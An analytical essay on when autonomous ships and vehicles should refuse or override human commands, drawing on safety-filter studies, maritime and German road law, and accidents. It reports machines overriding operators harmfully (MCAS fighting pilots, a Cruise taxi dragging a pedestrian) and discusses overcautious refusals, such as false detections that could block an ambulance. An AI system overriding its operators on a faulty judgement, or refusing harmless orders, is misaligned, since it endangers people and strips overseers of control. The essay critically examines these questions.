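The acceptable courses fall into two separate ranges, so a tiny difference in the order can produce a very different response. Under the distance limit alone, an order of 083° would become 058° and an order of 084° would become 109°. Chaubey and colleagues handle such choices with a yes-or-no variable for each side of each obstacle. In the worst case, every extra variable doubles the computing time, but in a maze with five obstacles their filter took an average of 1.8 milliseconds per decision.

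The weights matter as much as the limit. The ship could also stay on 090° and slow from 10 knots to about 6.7, which would again leave a mile between the ships. If the weights make a speed change of one knot count the same as a course change of less than about 6°, slowing down is a smaller change than turning to 109°. A traffic service that wants the ship to go exactly east would probably prefer slowing down, but one that wants it out of the channel quickly would not. Engineers who set the weights are therefore in effect guessing the sender's purpose.

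The corrected course is reliable only if the motion model is accurate. If the ship turns along a circle with a radius of 0.3 miles, as a real ship might, steering 109° leaves only 0.82 miles between the ships. The filter would have to choose about 115° instead.

### A filter on the water

Paine, Long and colleagues (2026) tested a filter for small uncrewed boats in *Distributed Control Barrier Functions for Safe Multi-Vehicle Navigation in Heterogeneous USV Fleets*. The filter adjusts thrust and rudder to keep each boat at least 15 metres from the others. It uses a control barrier function, a quantity that is positive while the boat is safe and reaches zero at the limit. For two boats D metres apart, this quantity is

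h = D² − 15²

The filter lets h shrink, but more and more slowly as it approaches zero:

rate of change of h ≥ −h

For boats heading straight at each other, this limits their closing speed to (D² − 225)/2D metres per second, where D is the distance between them in metres. The limit is 8 metres per second at 25 metres, 4.4 at 20 metres and about 1 at 16 metres. The filter can't control the other boat, so it allows for the most dangerous move that boat can make. If the other boat can approach at 2 metres per second, the filter's own boat must retreat at about 1 metre per second when they are 16 metres apart.

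In the simulations, boats started around a 64-metre circle and set off at once for the opposite side at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each boat met up to three others at a time. Paine and colleagues tested the filter, ordinary software that follows COLREG, and a combination of the two in 100,000 encounters each. They counted a near miss when boats came within 10 metres of each other and a collision when they came within 3.

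| Method | Near misses | Collisions | Extra time | Extra distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLREG software only | 929 | 34 | 22% | 3.6% |
| Filter only | 174 | 0 | 24% | 25% |
| Both | 13 | 0 | 21% | 5.4% |

Combining the COLREG software with the filter worked best, apparently because the software made boats slow down early and let others pass, so the filter had less to correct. The filter alone avoided collisions but sent boats on long detours. This is a good reason to use a filter to back up sensible planning rather than replace it.

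Every near miss broke the filter's 15-metre separation limit by at least 5 metres. Sometimes no available action meets all the filter's conditions, because boats start too close together, block one another or drift with the wind. The filter then relaxes the conditions it can't meet, at a heavy penalty, and chooses the best remaining action. A developer who advertises "guaranteed" separation should report how often its filter does this.

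The absence of collisions is strong evidence that they are rare under these conditions, although the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 100,000. The simulated disturbances were gentle, at no more than 0.02 metres per second. On the water, the team ran three uncrewed boats of different types alongside a crewed one for about an hour. The crewed boat's driver sometimes ignored COLREG on purpose and tried to go straight across, and the uncrewed boats avoided the crewed boat.

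The method also assumes that a boat can move at least as fast as any neighbour. This is reasonable for a fleet of small craft, but a loaded tanker can't get out of the way of a fast ferry whose captain is trying to hit it. For a tanker, engineers would have to rule out some of the ferry's possible moves, as they do in reachability analysis.

### Filters for remote drivers

A filter can also check a remote driver's steering and speed, an approach engineers call shared control. *Steering Action-aware Adaptive Cruise Control for Teleoperated Driving* (Schimpe, Majstorovic and Diermeyer, 2022) proposes a version that overrides the driver's speed but never the steering. This is meant to keep the vehicle able to stop safely whichever way the driver turns the wheel.

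Twenty times a second, the software calculates the paths the vehicle would take if the driver turned the wheel at various rates while the vehicle braked to a halt within two seconds. It finds the path with the shortest clear distance ahead and sets the speed so that the vehicle can stop within that distance. The vehicle therefore slows down when the driver steers towards a parked car, even if they don't touch the brake.

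In a simulation, a computer issued the driver's commands, which were to travel at 5 metres per second along a straight line past five obstacles, each closer to the line than the last. A filter that could change only the vehicle's speed slowed it to about 4 metres per second near the second obstacle and 2 near the third, and stopped it before the fourth, at the 65-metre mark. With a comparison filter that could also steer, the vehicle passed the first three obstacles at full speed, moved slightly aside for the fourth and stopped before the fifth, at about 100 metres. In a test with a person driving a one-tenth-scale vehicle, the speed-only filter stopped it after about 25 seconds, when the driver's steering would have led to a collision.

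An advantage of the speed-only filter is that the vehicle never turns unless the driver turns it. But the filter also stops the vehicle for obstacles that a slight turn would avoid, which may leave a remotely driven vehicle in an awkward place. The tests used only stationary obstacles, so they don't show how well the filter would work in traffic.

*Active Safety System for Semi-Autonomous Teleoperated Vehicles* (Saparia, Schimpe and Ferranti, 2021) proposes a compromise in which the software may steer, but incurs a penalty if its steering differs from the driver's by more than a set angle. On the driver's screen, a green cone shows everywhere the software might take the vehicle, and white tracks show the path it currently plans. This should make interventions less surprising, but the team tested the system with a simulated driver, so the test couldn't show whether it does.

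The safety filter should run on the vehicle, because corrections from a control centre could arrive late or not at all. It still receives commands from a remote driver who was reacting to an earlier scene. *Shared Control of Teleoperated Vehicles with Delay Compensated Safety Filtering* (2025) therefore allows for delays in both the sensor data and the driver's commands.

A filter can't avoid an obstacle the vehicle hasn't detected. An earlier system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology left a driver in control of a small uncrewed vehicle unless the vehicle was about to leave a safe area. In tests with 20 drivers on an outdoor obstacle course, the system cut collisions by 78% while the vehicle's speed rose by 26%. MIT News reported that most of the few remaining collisions happened when the camera failed to identify an obstacle.

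### When pulling over causes harm

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres). She survived with serious injuries.

The car moved without an order from anyone outside it. Investigators hired by Cruise found that the software had mistaken the crash for a side impact and so carried out its usual response, which was to clear the lane. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change when they pull over or stay in place after a collision.

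"Refuse and stop" can mean staying still or moving to a better place to stop. Staying still was clearly right in this case, but after a minor scrape on a motorway it might leave passengers in the path of a truck. The car has to predict the consequences of each option, as it would for a command from outside, just after an event that may have damaged its sensors.

A distance check would not have helped if the software had lost track of the person under the car. A stricter rule would keep the car still after any collision that might involve a person until someone confirms that nobody is underneath. Waiting does little harm on a slow city street, but the rule would need an exception for fire or fast traffic. To confirm this reliably, the remote operator would also need a camera view of the ground beside and under the car.

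### Who should have the last word

The strongest case for letting a machine overrule a person comes from the US Air Force, which has fitted F-16 fighters with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system since 2014. The system repeatedly predicts whether the aircraft can still pull up in time to clear the terrain on a digital map. Just before it would be too late, the system rolls the wings level, pulls the nose up and then returns control to the pilot. In 2016 it saved a student pilot in Arizona who had lost consciousness during a hard turn and whose aircraft was diving towards the ground. By the early 2020s, the Air Force credited the system with saving at least ten pilots.

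Its designers put doing no harm and staying out of the pilot's way ahead of avoiding the ground. The system therefore waits until a competent pilot would almost certainly have acted, and a pilot who disagrees can override it. Rescuing an unconscious pilot is easier to justify than most vetoes, because the machine has no judgement to overrule. A count of rescues leaves out both needless interventions and crashes the system failed to prevent.

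The Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of software wrongly counteracting its operators' commands. Two of these airliners crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The aircraft had software called MCAS, which moved the tailplane to push the nose down when the nose seemed too high. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time, and in both accidents that sensor gave a false reading. The pilots repeatedly pulled the nose up and the software pushed it down again, more than 20 times on the Indonesian flight.

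Pilots could disable MCAS with a pair of switches that cut electric power to the tailplane, but before the first crash Boeing had not described the software in the pilots' manuals. The Ethiopian crew used the switches but then couldn't move the tailplane by hand at the aircraft's high speed. They restored the power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. Boeing's revised software compares two sensors, acts only once each time the nose seems too high, and can't push the nose down with more force than the pilots can counter by pulling back.

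The F-16 system and MCAS could both move an aircraft against the pilot's wishes, so the difference in their results must come from how they did it. The F-16 system compares the aircraft's position with a map of the ground, which doesn't move. It acts briefly and then returns control to the pilot. MCAS relied on one fragile sensor and kept acting even when the pilots' resistance was good reason to doubt that sensor. A ship or car that overrules an operator should treat repeated resistance as evidence that its prediction may be wrong, and check that prediction against another sensor.

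IMO's MASS Code requires an override to be simple and independent of the system it overrides, presumably because an override that people can't find or physically use is not much better than none. German law, by contrast, limits human control by requiring driverless cars to refuse remote instructions that would endanger people. These rules are compatible if the duty to refuse applies to instructions sent to an automated car and the override gives control to a person who can see the danger.

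### When disobedience helps

A collision is bad for nearly everyone, so a machine needs little information about its operator to avoid one. Overruling an operator who seems to have chosen badly by their own standards is harder. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) presents a mathematical model of this problem. In the model, a person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. The robot infers what the person wants from their orders and chooses whether to follow each one.

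The person tends to choose better orders but makes mistakes:

P(order) ∝ exp(value of order / β)

A larger β means more mistakes. The robot's "autonomy advantage" is the average extra value it achieves by acting on what it has learned instead of following the order:

Δ = average of [value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

A robot's advantage is measured against a robot that always obeys, so it can gain an advantage only by sometimes disobeying. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot that has a correct model and makes the best use of its orders does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and strictly better unless the person always gives the best order.

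Suppose a sheltered route is worth 3 to a ferry captain and a shorter, rougher one 1. With β = 2, the value Milli and colleagues used in most of their simulations, the captain orders the sheltered route 73% of the time and the rough one by mistake 27%. Software that always obeys gets an average of 2.46 per trip. Software that has learned the captain's preference always takes the sheltered route and gets 3, an advantage of 0.54.

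Now suppose the captain prefers the sheltered route because passengers get seasick on the rough one, but the software's model includes only time and fuel. The software treats every order for the sheltered route as a mistake and always takes the rough one. It gets 1 per trip, so its advantage is −1.46 and the captain would be better off with software that obeyed.

In the simulations too, a robot whose model left out features that the person cared about disobeyed too often and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. A robot whose model included irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary, but it still did better than one that always obeyed and eventually reached the best possible result. Engineers who aren't sure whether seasickness matters should therefore include it in the model.

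Milli and colleagues also tested a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether it would have chosen each action itself, judging from that order alone. With the learning method they used, the answer should nearly always be yes. If it is often no, the model probably can't explain what the person wants, so the robot keeps obeying. With features missing, this robot did better than one without the check, and with a complete model it did just as well.

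"Should Robots Be Obedient?" recommends that robots err on the side of obedience for now. This is sensible advice about preferences, but it doesn't settle what a car should do when an order would endanger a cyclist. The paper's model includes one person, whose wishes the robot shares, and nobody else who could get hurt. It also treats each order as independent of the next, so it leaves out orders that limit later choices, such as one that sends a ship into a narrowing channel. For a vehicle, the advice applies best to destinations, routes and comfort, which the passenger or operator usually understands better than the software does.

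### Which refusals people should be able to override

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, argue that people should be able to override some refusals but not others, depending on why the machine refused. Overriding a refusal is useless when the task is impossible. They also rule out an override when obeying would endanger other people nearby, because those people haven't agreed to the risk.

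A user could override the machine when the only danger is to themselves, or when it objects that the order is illegal, unethical or antisocial. But the user would have to understand which rule they are breaking and accept liability for it. For example, a passenger who needs to get to hospital could force a robotaxi to make an illegal U-turn. If the machine refuses because the task would damage it or be inefficient, the user could override it only in an emergency.

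Distinguishing risks by who bears them is useful, but it works less well for vehicles than for household robots. When a remote operator orders a car through floodwater, the passengers are in danger but the operator is not. If the car treats this as a risk to the "user", the operator could accept it on the passengers' behalf. For remote commands, danger to people on board should count as a risk to others unless those people have accepted it themselves.

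Illegal manoeuvres on the road are also often dangerous, because many traffic rules exist to protect other people. A U-turn that might be harmless on an empty street could kill someone on a busy one, so a car has to predict the result before deciding whether to allow an override, rather than just check whether the turn is an offence. A passenger's promise to pay for any harm doesn't remove this need, because it doesn't protect a cyclist from being hit.

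A ban on overriding refusals that protect others also depends on the machine identifying the danger correctly. If a dirty sensor makes a car report a pedestrian who isn't there, the car could block an ambulance for as long as the fault lasts. Slavkovik and colleagues accept that machines are sometimes wrong, but the ban leaves the operator no way to correct this mistake. One solution would be to let a qualified person challenge the evidence but not dismiss the danger. They could supply another camera view, or drive the vehicle themselves at walking pace if they can see the way is clear.

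### What a refusal should tell the operator

Slavkovik and colleagues want a machine to explain every refusal in a way that suits its cause. If it has tried and failed, it should report what it attempted and what happened. If it refuses for safety, it should provide the safety analysis. If the order breaks a rule, it should name the rule and explain why it exists. They also ask the machine to explain why it couldn't have decided otherwise. This is demanding but useful, because the software has to show that it considered alternatives.

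An operator with a few seconds to respond can't read a safety analysis. The ship in the example could send the service a short version: "Unable to take 090° now. Would pass 0.3 miles from northbound ship in 17 minutes. Turning to 109° instead, then 090° in about 15 minutes." This gives the predicted harm, what the ship is doing instead and roughly when it will follow the original order. It also lets the service correct a mistake, for instance by replying that the other ship is about to turn west. The ship can log the full analysis for investigators.

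A machine that silently alters a command may be harder to work with than one that refuses openly. The operator may think the steering is faulty, or repeat the command more forcefully. *Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (2024) warns that shared control can add to a remote driver's workload, because the driver has to work out what the system is doing as well as where the vehicle is going.

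In Chaubey and colleagues' study, 66 people used a joystick to steer a simulated robot through a maze, once with a safety filter and once without. Nobody collided while using the filter. People also finished faster with it, even when the researchers counted only the collision-free parts of the unassisted runs. Participants reported less mental effort and frustration with the filter, felt safer, and said the robot followed their actions more accurately. This last result is surprising, since only the filter ever changed their commands. Perhaps people judged the robot by whether it went where they wanted rather than by whether it copied every joystick movement.

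The maze had fixed walls and the filter had a perfect model of the robot, so the filter's corrections were always justified. People might feel much less in control with a filter that also braked unnecessarily, for example at shadows. Collisions also had little consequence for the participants, since they only sent the robot back to the start or to the last goal it had reached.

Some participants took more risks because of the filter. One described choosing shorter, more aggressive routes with it and slower, more careful ones without it. People who used the filter first also took longer when they later steered without it, which Chaubey and colleagues interpret as a possible sign of reliance. Such reliance would be a problem for a remote driver if a camera failed and the filter no longer detected an obstacle, so operators should regularly practise without the filter in a simulator.

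## What maritime rules require of the machine's judgement

The master of a conventional ship takes orders and requests from many people, but has overriding authority on safety under ship safety rules. An owner can choose the port and set the schedule, and a traffic service can tell the ship to wait, but if the master judges that complying would endanger the ship, the master decides what to do instead. This works partly because the master is a trained person, close to the bridge, who would suffer from a bad decision along with everyone else on board.

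IMO (2026) kept this principle in the MASS Code. Under the Code, companies should maintain the master's overriding authority in their safety procedures, and each ship should have a human master at all times, however it operates. The master may work from a control centre ashore unless people are on board, in which case the master should be on board too. A ship may have several masters during a voyage but only one at a time, and each should have enough time to understand the situation before taking over.

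These provisions make it clear who answers for a harmful order. How much of the judging the ship's software should do is less clear.

### What IMO asks of the navigation system

The chapter on navigation applies to systems that navigate by themselves and to systems that a person ashore uses to navigate the ship. In both cases, voyage plans get the most thorough check. Under paragraph 16.4.1.1, the system should have a means of ensuring that a plan it receives is safe. A change to the plan needs the same approval from the master as the plan itself.

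Under paragraph 16.4.2, the system should continuously analyse the current situation and predict what will follow, taking into account the goals of the operation and what the system can do. IMO sets no time horizon for these predictions, so a system that predicts three minutes ahead and one that predicts thirty minutes ahead could both arguably comply.

A more serious gap is that IMO does not explicitly ask for a prediction of an order's effects before the ship carries it out. In the two-ship example, software that predicts only from the present course would show no danger until the turn had begun. An order might count as one of the "operation goals and objectives" that the system should consider, depending on how each maritime authority reads the phrase.

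Under paragraph 16.4.3, avoiding action should comply with COLREG and not create another situation of intolerable risk. IMO defines intolerable risk only as risk that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which gives engineers no numerical limit. The company seeking approval has to agree on the evaluation criteria with the maritime authority, so two countries could accept quite different limits.

This paragraph also covers only actions taken to avoid a collision or grounding. If a traffic service orders a ship to turn east to keep clear of a ferry, the turn is arguably an avoiding action, so it should not create a new danger. If a remote operator orders the same turn to save fuel, the paragraph doesn't apply, even though the ship would pass just as close to the other vessel.

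IMO also wants the navigation system to coordinate with the ship's other systems to prevent conflicting operational commands. For example, a docking system shouldn't put the engine astern while the navigation system is commanding full ahead. This provision (paragraph 16.3.2) concerns equipment and does not rank one person's order above another's. Aviation regulators had to write such a ranking after the Überlingen collision. Ships have less need for one because the master can choose between two conflicting orders, but the software still needs a rule to follow until the master answers.

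### Oversight in one direction

Under paragraph 8.7, the crew and remote operators should be able to interpret information from the system, verify its decisions and override it. They should always be ready to take over its functions. The paragraph does not provide for the system to verify human decisions.

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues from a late draft that this human oversight seems to contradict the Code's own definition of autonomy, and questions whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. The contradiction looks milder in the adopted text, which uses "autonomous" for equipment that can determine its own actions without human intervention under specified conditions. A ship can do that while a person watches and remains able to step in. Friedman's doubt about autonomy in practice is stronger,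 because a person who must always be ready to take over can't do much else.

### A harmful order from a remote operator

Suppose a remote operator orders the ship in the earlier example to turn to 090°, which would take it within 0.31 nautical miles of the other ship. The operator is authorized and the message is genuine, so the order meets paragraph 17.2.10's requirement for authenticated sources. It also comes from the one place that has control of the ship, as paragraph 18.2.5 requires.

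The order might still need the master's approval. IMO wants the system to keep the ship within set limits of its planned route, so an operator who sends it beyond those limits has arguably changed the voyage plan. But ships often leave their planned track briefly to avoid other vessels, and waiting for approval each time could be dangerous, so an operator could reasonably treat a 15-minute detour as ordinary manoeuvring.

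If the ship turns, its software should predict the close pass and raise an alert. The IMO wants alerts to give operators enough information to understand the consequences of the situation, and wants the master to receive the alerts at all times. The master can then override the operator. In the example, the master has time to do this because the ship can still safely turn back north for several minutes.

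Suppose an order sends a ship at 12 knots straight towards a shoal 0.4 nautical miles away, and the ship needs 0.3 miles to turn clear. It covers the spare 0.1 miles in 30 seconds, and in that time a master ashore would have to notice an alert, understand it and take control. Paragraph 8.7 calls for "ample time" to do this, but an alert that comes after the order cannot provide it.

If the master and the operator are in different places, an override also has to transfer control, because IMO wants only one location to have control. Otherwise the operator could send the 090° order again. The bigger problem is that the operator may also be the master. The same person would then send the harmful order and be responsible for catching it, and on an uncrewed ship the software may be the only other check.

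### An order from a traffic service

Under the Code, a traffic service is a third party and has no direct control of the navigation system. Remote operators should be able to exchange information and commands with third parties, so an order to turn to 090° would normally go to the master or an operator, who would decide what to send to the ship.

A person can therefore assess the traffic service's order before the ship acts. In the example, the master could propose 109° instead, or offer to slow down. An order from the ship's own remote operator may get no such review, although it can do just as much harm.

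The collision rules still apply after the ship accepts the traffic service's order. IMO requires autonomous ships to comply with COLREG and gives them no privilege over conventional ships. After turning to 090°, the ship must still give way when the rules require it, even if that means leaving the ordered course.

Digital radio could reduce the master's role in this. DNV's *IMO MSC 111*, a summary of the May 2026 session that adopted the Code, describes VDES, a system for exchanging data between ships and with the shore. Ships will be able to carry it voluntarily from 2028, and IMO's standards for it include authentication. A traffic service might then send orders that software could verify and read without human help. Shipping companies may want to let their ships act on such orders directly, but they should do so only if the software also assesses the consequences, because a genuine order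 can still be unsafe.

### Does the Code ever require a refusal?

The Code's chapters on operation, design and navigation do not require the system to refuse an order because of its predicted consequences. The table lists the provisions that come closest.

| Paragraph | Situation | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| 17.2.10 | Data comes from an unauthenticated source | The ship's systems do not accept it |
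| 18.2.5 | A second location tries to control the ship | Only one location can have control |
| 12.4.3 | An intruder has compromised the control centre | The ship enters a fallback state, or another location takes control |
| 16.4.1.1 | The master has not approved a voyage plan | The system cannot use the plan |
| 8.4.1 | The ship leaves its operational envelope | The ship enters a fallback state |

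The first four concern who sent the order or who approved it. The most forceful of them, paragraph 12.4.3, calls for a way to detect a security breach early and a separate mechanism for cutting off communications and control. The ship should accept control from the centre again only after someone has confirmed that the centre is secure. Until someone detects the breach, however, an intruder's orders would look as genuine as any others.

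Only the last provision in the table has much to do with consequences. An order to sail beyond the approved area, or into waves higher than the ship's limit, would eventually take the ship outside its envelope. The ship should then enter a fallback state, whatever the operator wants. But it need not do so until it has left the envelope, and by then the fallback states may be worse. IMO asks for an alert when a critical system is about to exceed its operational design domain. Many harmful orders would trigger neither provision, because a ship can hit another in calm weather and well inside its approved area.

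Under the more general principle in paragraph 9.1 of the Code, designers should minimise the threat to human life, other ships and the environment. A lawyer might argue that a system fails this test if it steers into another ship when ordered to. A builder could reply that an alarm and an override are enough, and would probably win, because the Code describes both in detail and never mentions refusing an order.

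Under the Code, a builder may still choose to make a vessel refuse some commands. The Code's definition of an "agent" includes software that supervises control actions, which could cover a safety filter that blocks a course set by a remote operator. The filter could not block an override, though, because paragraph 16.5 requires an override to take control immediately.

### Leaving the decision to the master

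IMO has good reasons not to require refusals yet. The master may have information the software lacks, for instance that the other ship has just agreed by radio to turn west. Refusing is also riskier at sea than on most roads, because a ship can't stop quickly. If a ship had to refuse every order its software rated dangerous, a faulty radar could keep it on a collision course.

A duty to refuse would also blur responsibility. If a ship refuses a turn and then runs aground, the master can blame the software and the builder can blame the master for not overriding it. *MASS Momentum* (Kei, 2026), written for the classification society ABS, describes autonomy as a continuum that still relies on people on board or ashore. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026), delegations at the May session also wanted to keep people central and warned against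 creating regulatory barriers while the technology is still developing.

The main objection to leaving the decision to the master is that the master may not be able to act in time. The radio link could fail just after a bad order arrives. A control centre may also operate several ships, and the Code's chapter on manning sets no limit on how many one master may be responsible for, so alerts from two ships could easily arrive together. Leaving the decision to the master also does nothing about the master's own mistakes.

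A duty to predict and warn seems better than a duty to refuse or the current absence of a rule. Before carrying out an order, the system would predict the result. If it found a serious danger, it would show the operator the prediction and wait for confirmation while keeping to the safest available course. The master could still insist on the order. For the order to turn to 090°, this would take a few seconds and show the operator the close pass while the ships were still moving apart. Near the shoal, the ship would not yet have turned, so it would not need rescuing within 30 seconds.

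An override would have to be exempt from the wait, so a master who took control and steered towards the shoal would get a warning but no delay. Operators would also learn to confirm everything if there were too many false warnings. Even so, the rule would need little new technology. IMO already asks for continuous prediction, alerts that explain consequences, and software that gives operators feedback and confirmation where necessary. It does not require these things to happen before the ship carries out a command.

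### What classification societies add

Classification societies set technical standards for ships and check that ships meet them. A maritime authority can let an organization it recognizes issue an autonomous ship's safety certificate, and classification societies commonly do this kind of work. Their requirements therefore affect how builders put IMO's broad goals into practice.

For software and security, the Code refers to three requirements from IACS, the international association of classification societies. E22 covers computer-based systems, E26 covers the cyber resilience of the whole ship, and E27 covers that of individual systems and equipment. E22 divides computer systems into three categories by how dangerous a failure would be. Steering is in the highest category because losing it could immediately endanger the ship.

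This assesses the consequences of failures rather than of commands. A steering system that follows an order to turn a ship into another's path has not failed. The security requirements are similarly limited because they make orders harder to forge but don't ensure that a genuine order is wise. A classification society would have to add its own rule to make ships check orders before obeying them.

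### Warships

The Code excludes warships, naval auxiliaries and other government ships on non-commercial service. For armed American vessels, the nearest equivalent is Directive 3000.09, the US Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. The 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". If a weapon system can't complete an engagement within the time and area its operator intended, it must end the engagement or request further input from the operator.

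The directive goes further than the MASS Code by requiring the weapon system to stop by itself when continuing would no longer match what the operator intended. But the system must follow those intentions without evaluating them, so the directive offers little protection against an order that was harmful from the start. It also doesn't cover unarmed craft or ordinary navigation. If someone orders an uncrewed naval survey boat onto a shoal, neither the directive nor the Code requires the boat to flag or refuse the order.

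### A voluntary code until at least 2032

The Code took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not yet binding, so nearly every provision describes what a ship "should" do. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026) explains that the Code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. IMO invites governments to apply it to smaller cargo ships as far as practicable.

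IMO expects work on a binding version of its safety code for autonomous ships to continue in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032, according to Cyprus Mail's *IMO sets course for autonomous ships with first global safety code* (2026). DNV calls 2032 the earliest date and notes that the committee may have to revisit it. Some delegations argued in May that meeting the 2030 target should not matter more than the quality of the rules.

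Until then, governments are to gather evidence in what IMO calls an experience-building phase. The committee expects to develop a framework for it at its next session, from 14 to 18 December 2026, according to IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026). The U.S. Coast Guard expects governments to submit data on how the Code works in practice, which analysts can use to find where it needs changes.

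According to IMO, the committee saw no need yet in May for separate provisions on delegating the master's tasks, and it moved a Saudi Arabian proposal on interaction between people and automation to the experience-building phase. These open questions matter here because software that may refuse an order has in effect taken over part of the master's job.

Japan has proposed a standard form for governments' feedback. To help show whether masters catch harmful orders in time, it would be worth adding questions about how many orders operators withdrew after a warning, how many the master overrode, and how often a ship obeyed an order that led to a near miss. Ships should already log enough to reconstruct their operations, including automated decisions, but IMO asks them to keep the data for only 30 days. A company that reported once a year would have to extract these cases every month or lose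 most of them.

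## What road rules require of the machine's judgement

German road law, unlike the MASS Code, requires a driverless car to check any manoeuvre that its human supervisor orders from a distance, and to refuse if carrying it out would endanger people. This duty is in section 1e(2) of the Road Traffic Act, the *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), published by the Bundesministerium der Justiz, the federal justice ministry. The Act's rules for driverless vehicles date from 2021.

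### How a German driverless car handles an order

These rules cover driverless vehicles in an area the authorities have approved. Each vehicle has a technical supervisor, a person who can approve manoeuvres and switch off the automation but doesn't have to watch the vehicle all the time.

Suppose a broken-down van blocks the lane on a street with a solid centre line. The car can't pass without crossing the line, so it can't lawfully continue. Under number 3 of section 1e(2), it must enter a minimal risk condition, which the Act defines as standing still in the safest possible place with its hazard lights on. Under number 4, it must then propose ways to continue, such as crossing the line for 15 metres, and send the supervisor the data needed to judge them. The supervisor must approve a proposed manoeuvre if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre would not endanger road safety. This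 procedure makes sense only if the supervisor can sometimes approve manoeuvres that the traffic rules normally forbid.

The supervisor may also order a different manoeuvre, such as reversing to the last junction. Number 5 then requires the car to check the order. If the manoeuvre would endanger road users or bystanders, the car must not carry it out and must put itself into a minimal risk condition. In this example the car has already stopped, so it would normally stay where it is.

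Section 1e(3) allows for a less capable car. If some other problem prevents the car from coping alone, it is enough that the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre and that the car requests one in good time and carries it out by itself. This relaxes numbers 1 to 4 but not number 5, so a car that can't find a way forward must still be able to recognise a dangerous one. This requirement is reasonable because software can check a given path without being able to plan a good one, as Pek and colleagues' layer does.

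### What the check covers

Number 5 concerns danger to people, so scraping a parked car or breaking a traffic rule is not in itself a reason to refuse. Passengers presumably count as people taking part in traffic, although the Act's definition of a minimal risk condition lists them separately from other road users.

The Act does not state how likely the harm has to be or how far ahead the car must look. A cyclist two seconds away in the car's path clearly counts. The case is less clear if the manoeuvre takes the car safely past the van but leaves it on a level crossing behind a queue. A court could find that the manoeuvre endangered the passengers, but the manufacturer could argue that the manoeuvre ended once the car had passed the van.

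Without a threshold, manufacturers also have a reason to make their cars too cautious. A car that refused half of all harmless manoeuvres would still comply with number 5.

Number 5 provides only for stopping, which can be the more dangerous choice. Crawling to the shoulder was risky for the broken-down car described earlier, but staying in the motorway lane was riskier. If the smaller risk counts as endangering people, a literal reading would require the car to refuse the order and stay in the lane. The definition of a minimal risk condition allows a safer outcome, because it calls for the safest possible place. The car could refuse the order and then drive to the shoulder on its own initiative, though this seems an indirect way to do what it was ordered to do.

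A safety filter that slightly alters a dangerous manoeuvre is also hard to reconcile with number 5. The car could instead refuse the original manoeuvre, propose the corrected version and wait for approval. That takes longer, but the supervisor would know what the car was about to do.

Number 5 is also limited to manoeuvres. A wrong answer to a question of fact, as in the Austin school bus case, is not an order to manoeuvre, so the check might not apply to it. The car would still have to obey the traffic rules, but it might use the wrong answer to decide which rules applied.

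Having both the supervisor and the car check the manoeuvre may be less safe than it looks, because the supervisor relies on data the car supplies. If the van hides a child from the car's cameras, the supervisor probably can't see the child either, and both checks fail.

### The power to switch the car off

Under number 8, the supervisor or a passenger can deactivate the car at any time, and the car must then bring itself into a minimal risk condition. This is compatible with number 5 because the supervisor still can't force the car to make a manoeuvre it has found dangerous. In the dispute over a machine veto, German lawmakers have in effect allowed the car to refuse to move but not to refuse to stop.

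When a passenger presses the deactivation button, the car has to look for the safest possible place to stop rather than just cut the power. If it is on a level crossing, stopping at once could kill everyone on board, so it should clear the tracks first. The car must therefore assess the consequences of an order to stop, even though it can decide only where and how to stop.

The Act gives the supervisor no way to overrule a mistaken refusal, such as one caused by a dirty sensor. The supervisor can send the order again, but the car must refuse it for as long as the false detection lasts, so someone may have to go and move the car.

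Mistakes of this kind would be easier to study if companies had to count them. Section 1g requires the vehicle's keeper to store the number and times of approved manoeuvres, any commands sent from outside, and the delay on the radio link, on occasions that include interventions by the supervisor, accidents and near misses. The list has no separate entry for refusals, so an investigator would have to infer a refusal from a command that the car received but did not carry out.

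The duty to refuse comes from the Act itself. An implementing regulation known as AFGBV sets out how vehicles and operating areas are approved, and adds detailed technical requirements and qualifications for supervisors. It took effect on 1 July 2022, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *Road Traffic Remote Control Regulation* (2024), an early draft of Germany's separate ordinance on remote driving.

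### When a person steers from a distance

Germany treats remote driving differently. Under the Bundesministerium für Verkehr's *Verordnung über Ausnahmen von straßenverkehrsrechtlichen Vorschriften für ferngelenkte Kraftfahrzeuge* (2025), the person steering is legally the driver, must be in Germany and may drive only one vehicle at a time. The regulation took effect on 1 December 2025 and expires on 30 November 2030. According to heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads*, a Berlin car-sharing service will be allowed to deliver rental cars to customers' doors this way.

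The ordinance's technical requirements contain no counterpart to number 5, so the car doesn't have to examine each steering command and refuse the dangerous ones. It must detect for itself when it loses a data connection it needs, when a system relevant to driving fails, and when it reaches the edge of its approved area. After a lost connection or a system failure, it must be able to reach a minimal risk condition by itself without endangering other road users. At the edge of the area, the remote driver may stop it instead.

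These checks establish whether the person can still control the car properly, and have little to do with the commands that person gives. The nearest thing to an assessment of commands is the emergency braking system that every remotely driven car must have. It may stop the driver from hitting a stationary car ahead, but it would not normally stop them from turning the wrong way into a one-way street. On motorways the car also needs a lane-keeping system, and its speed can never exceed 80 km/h.

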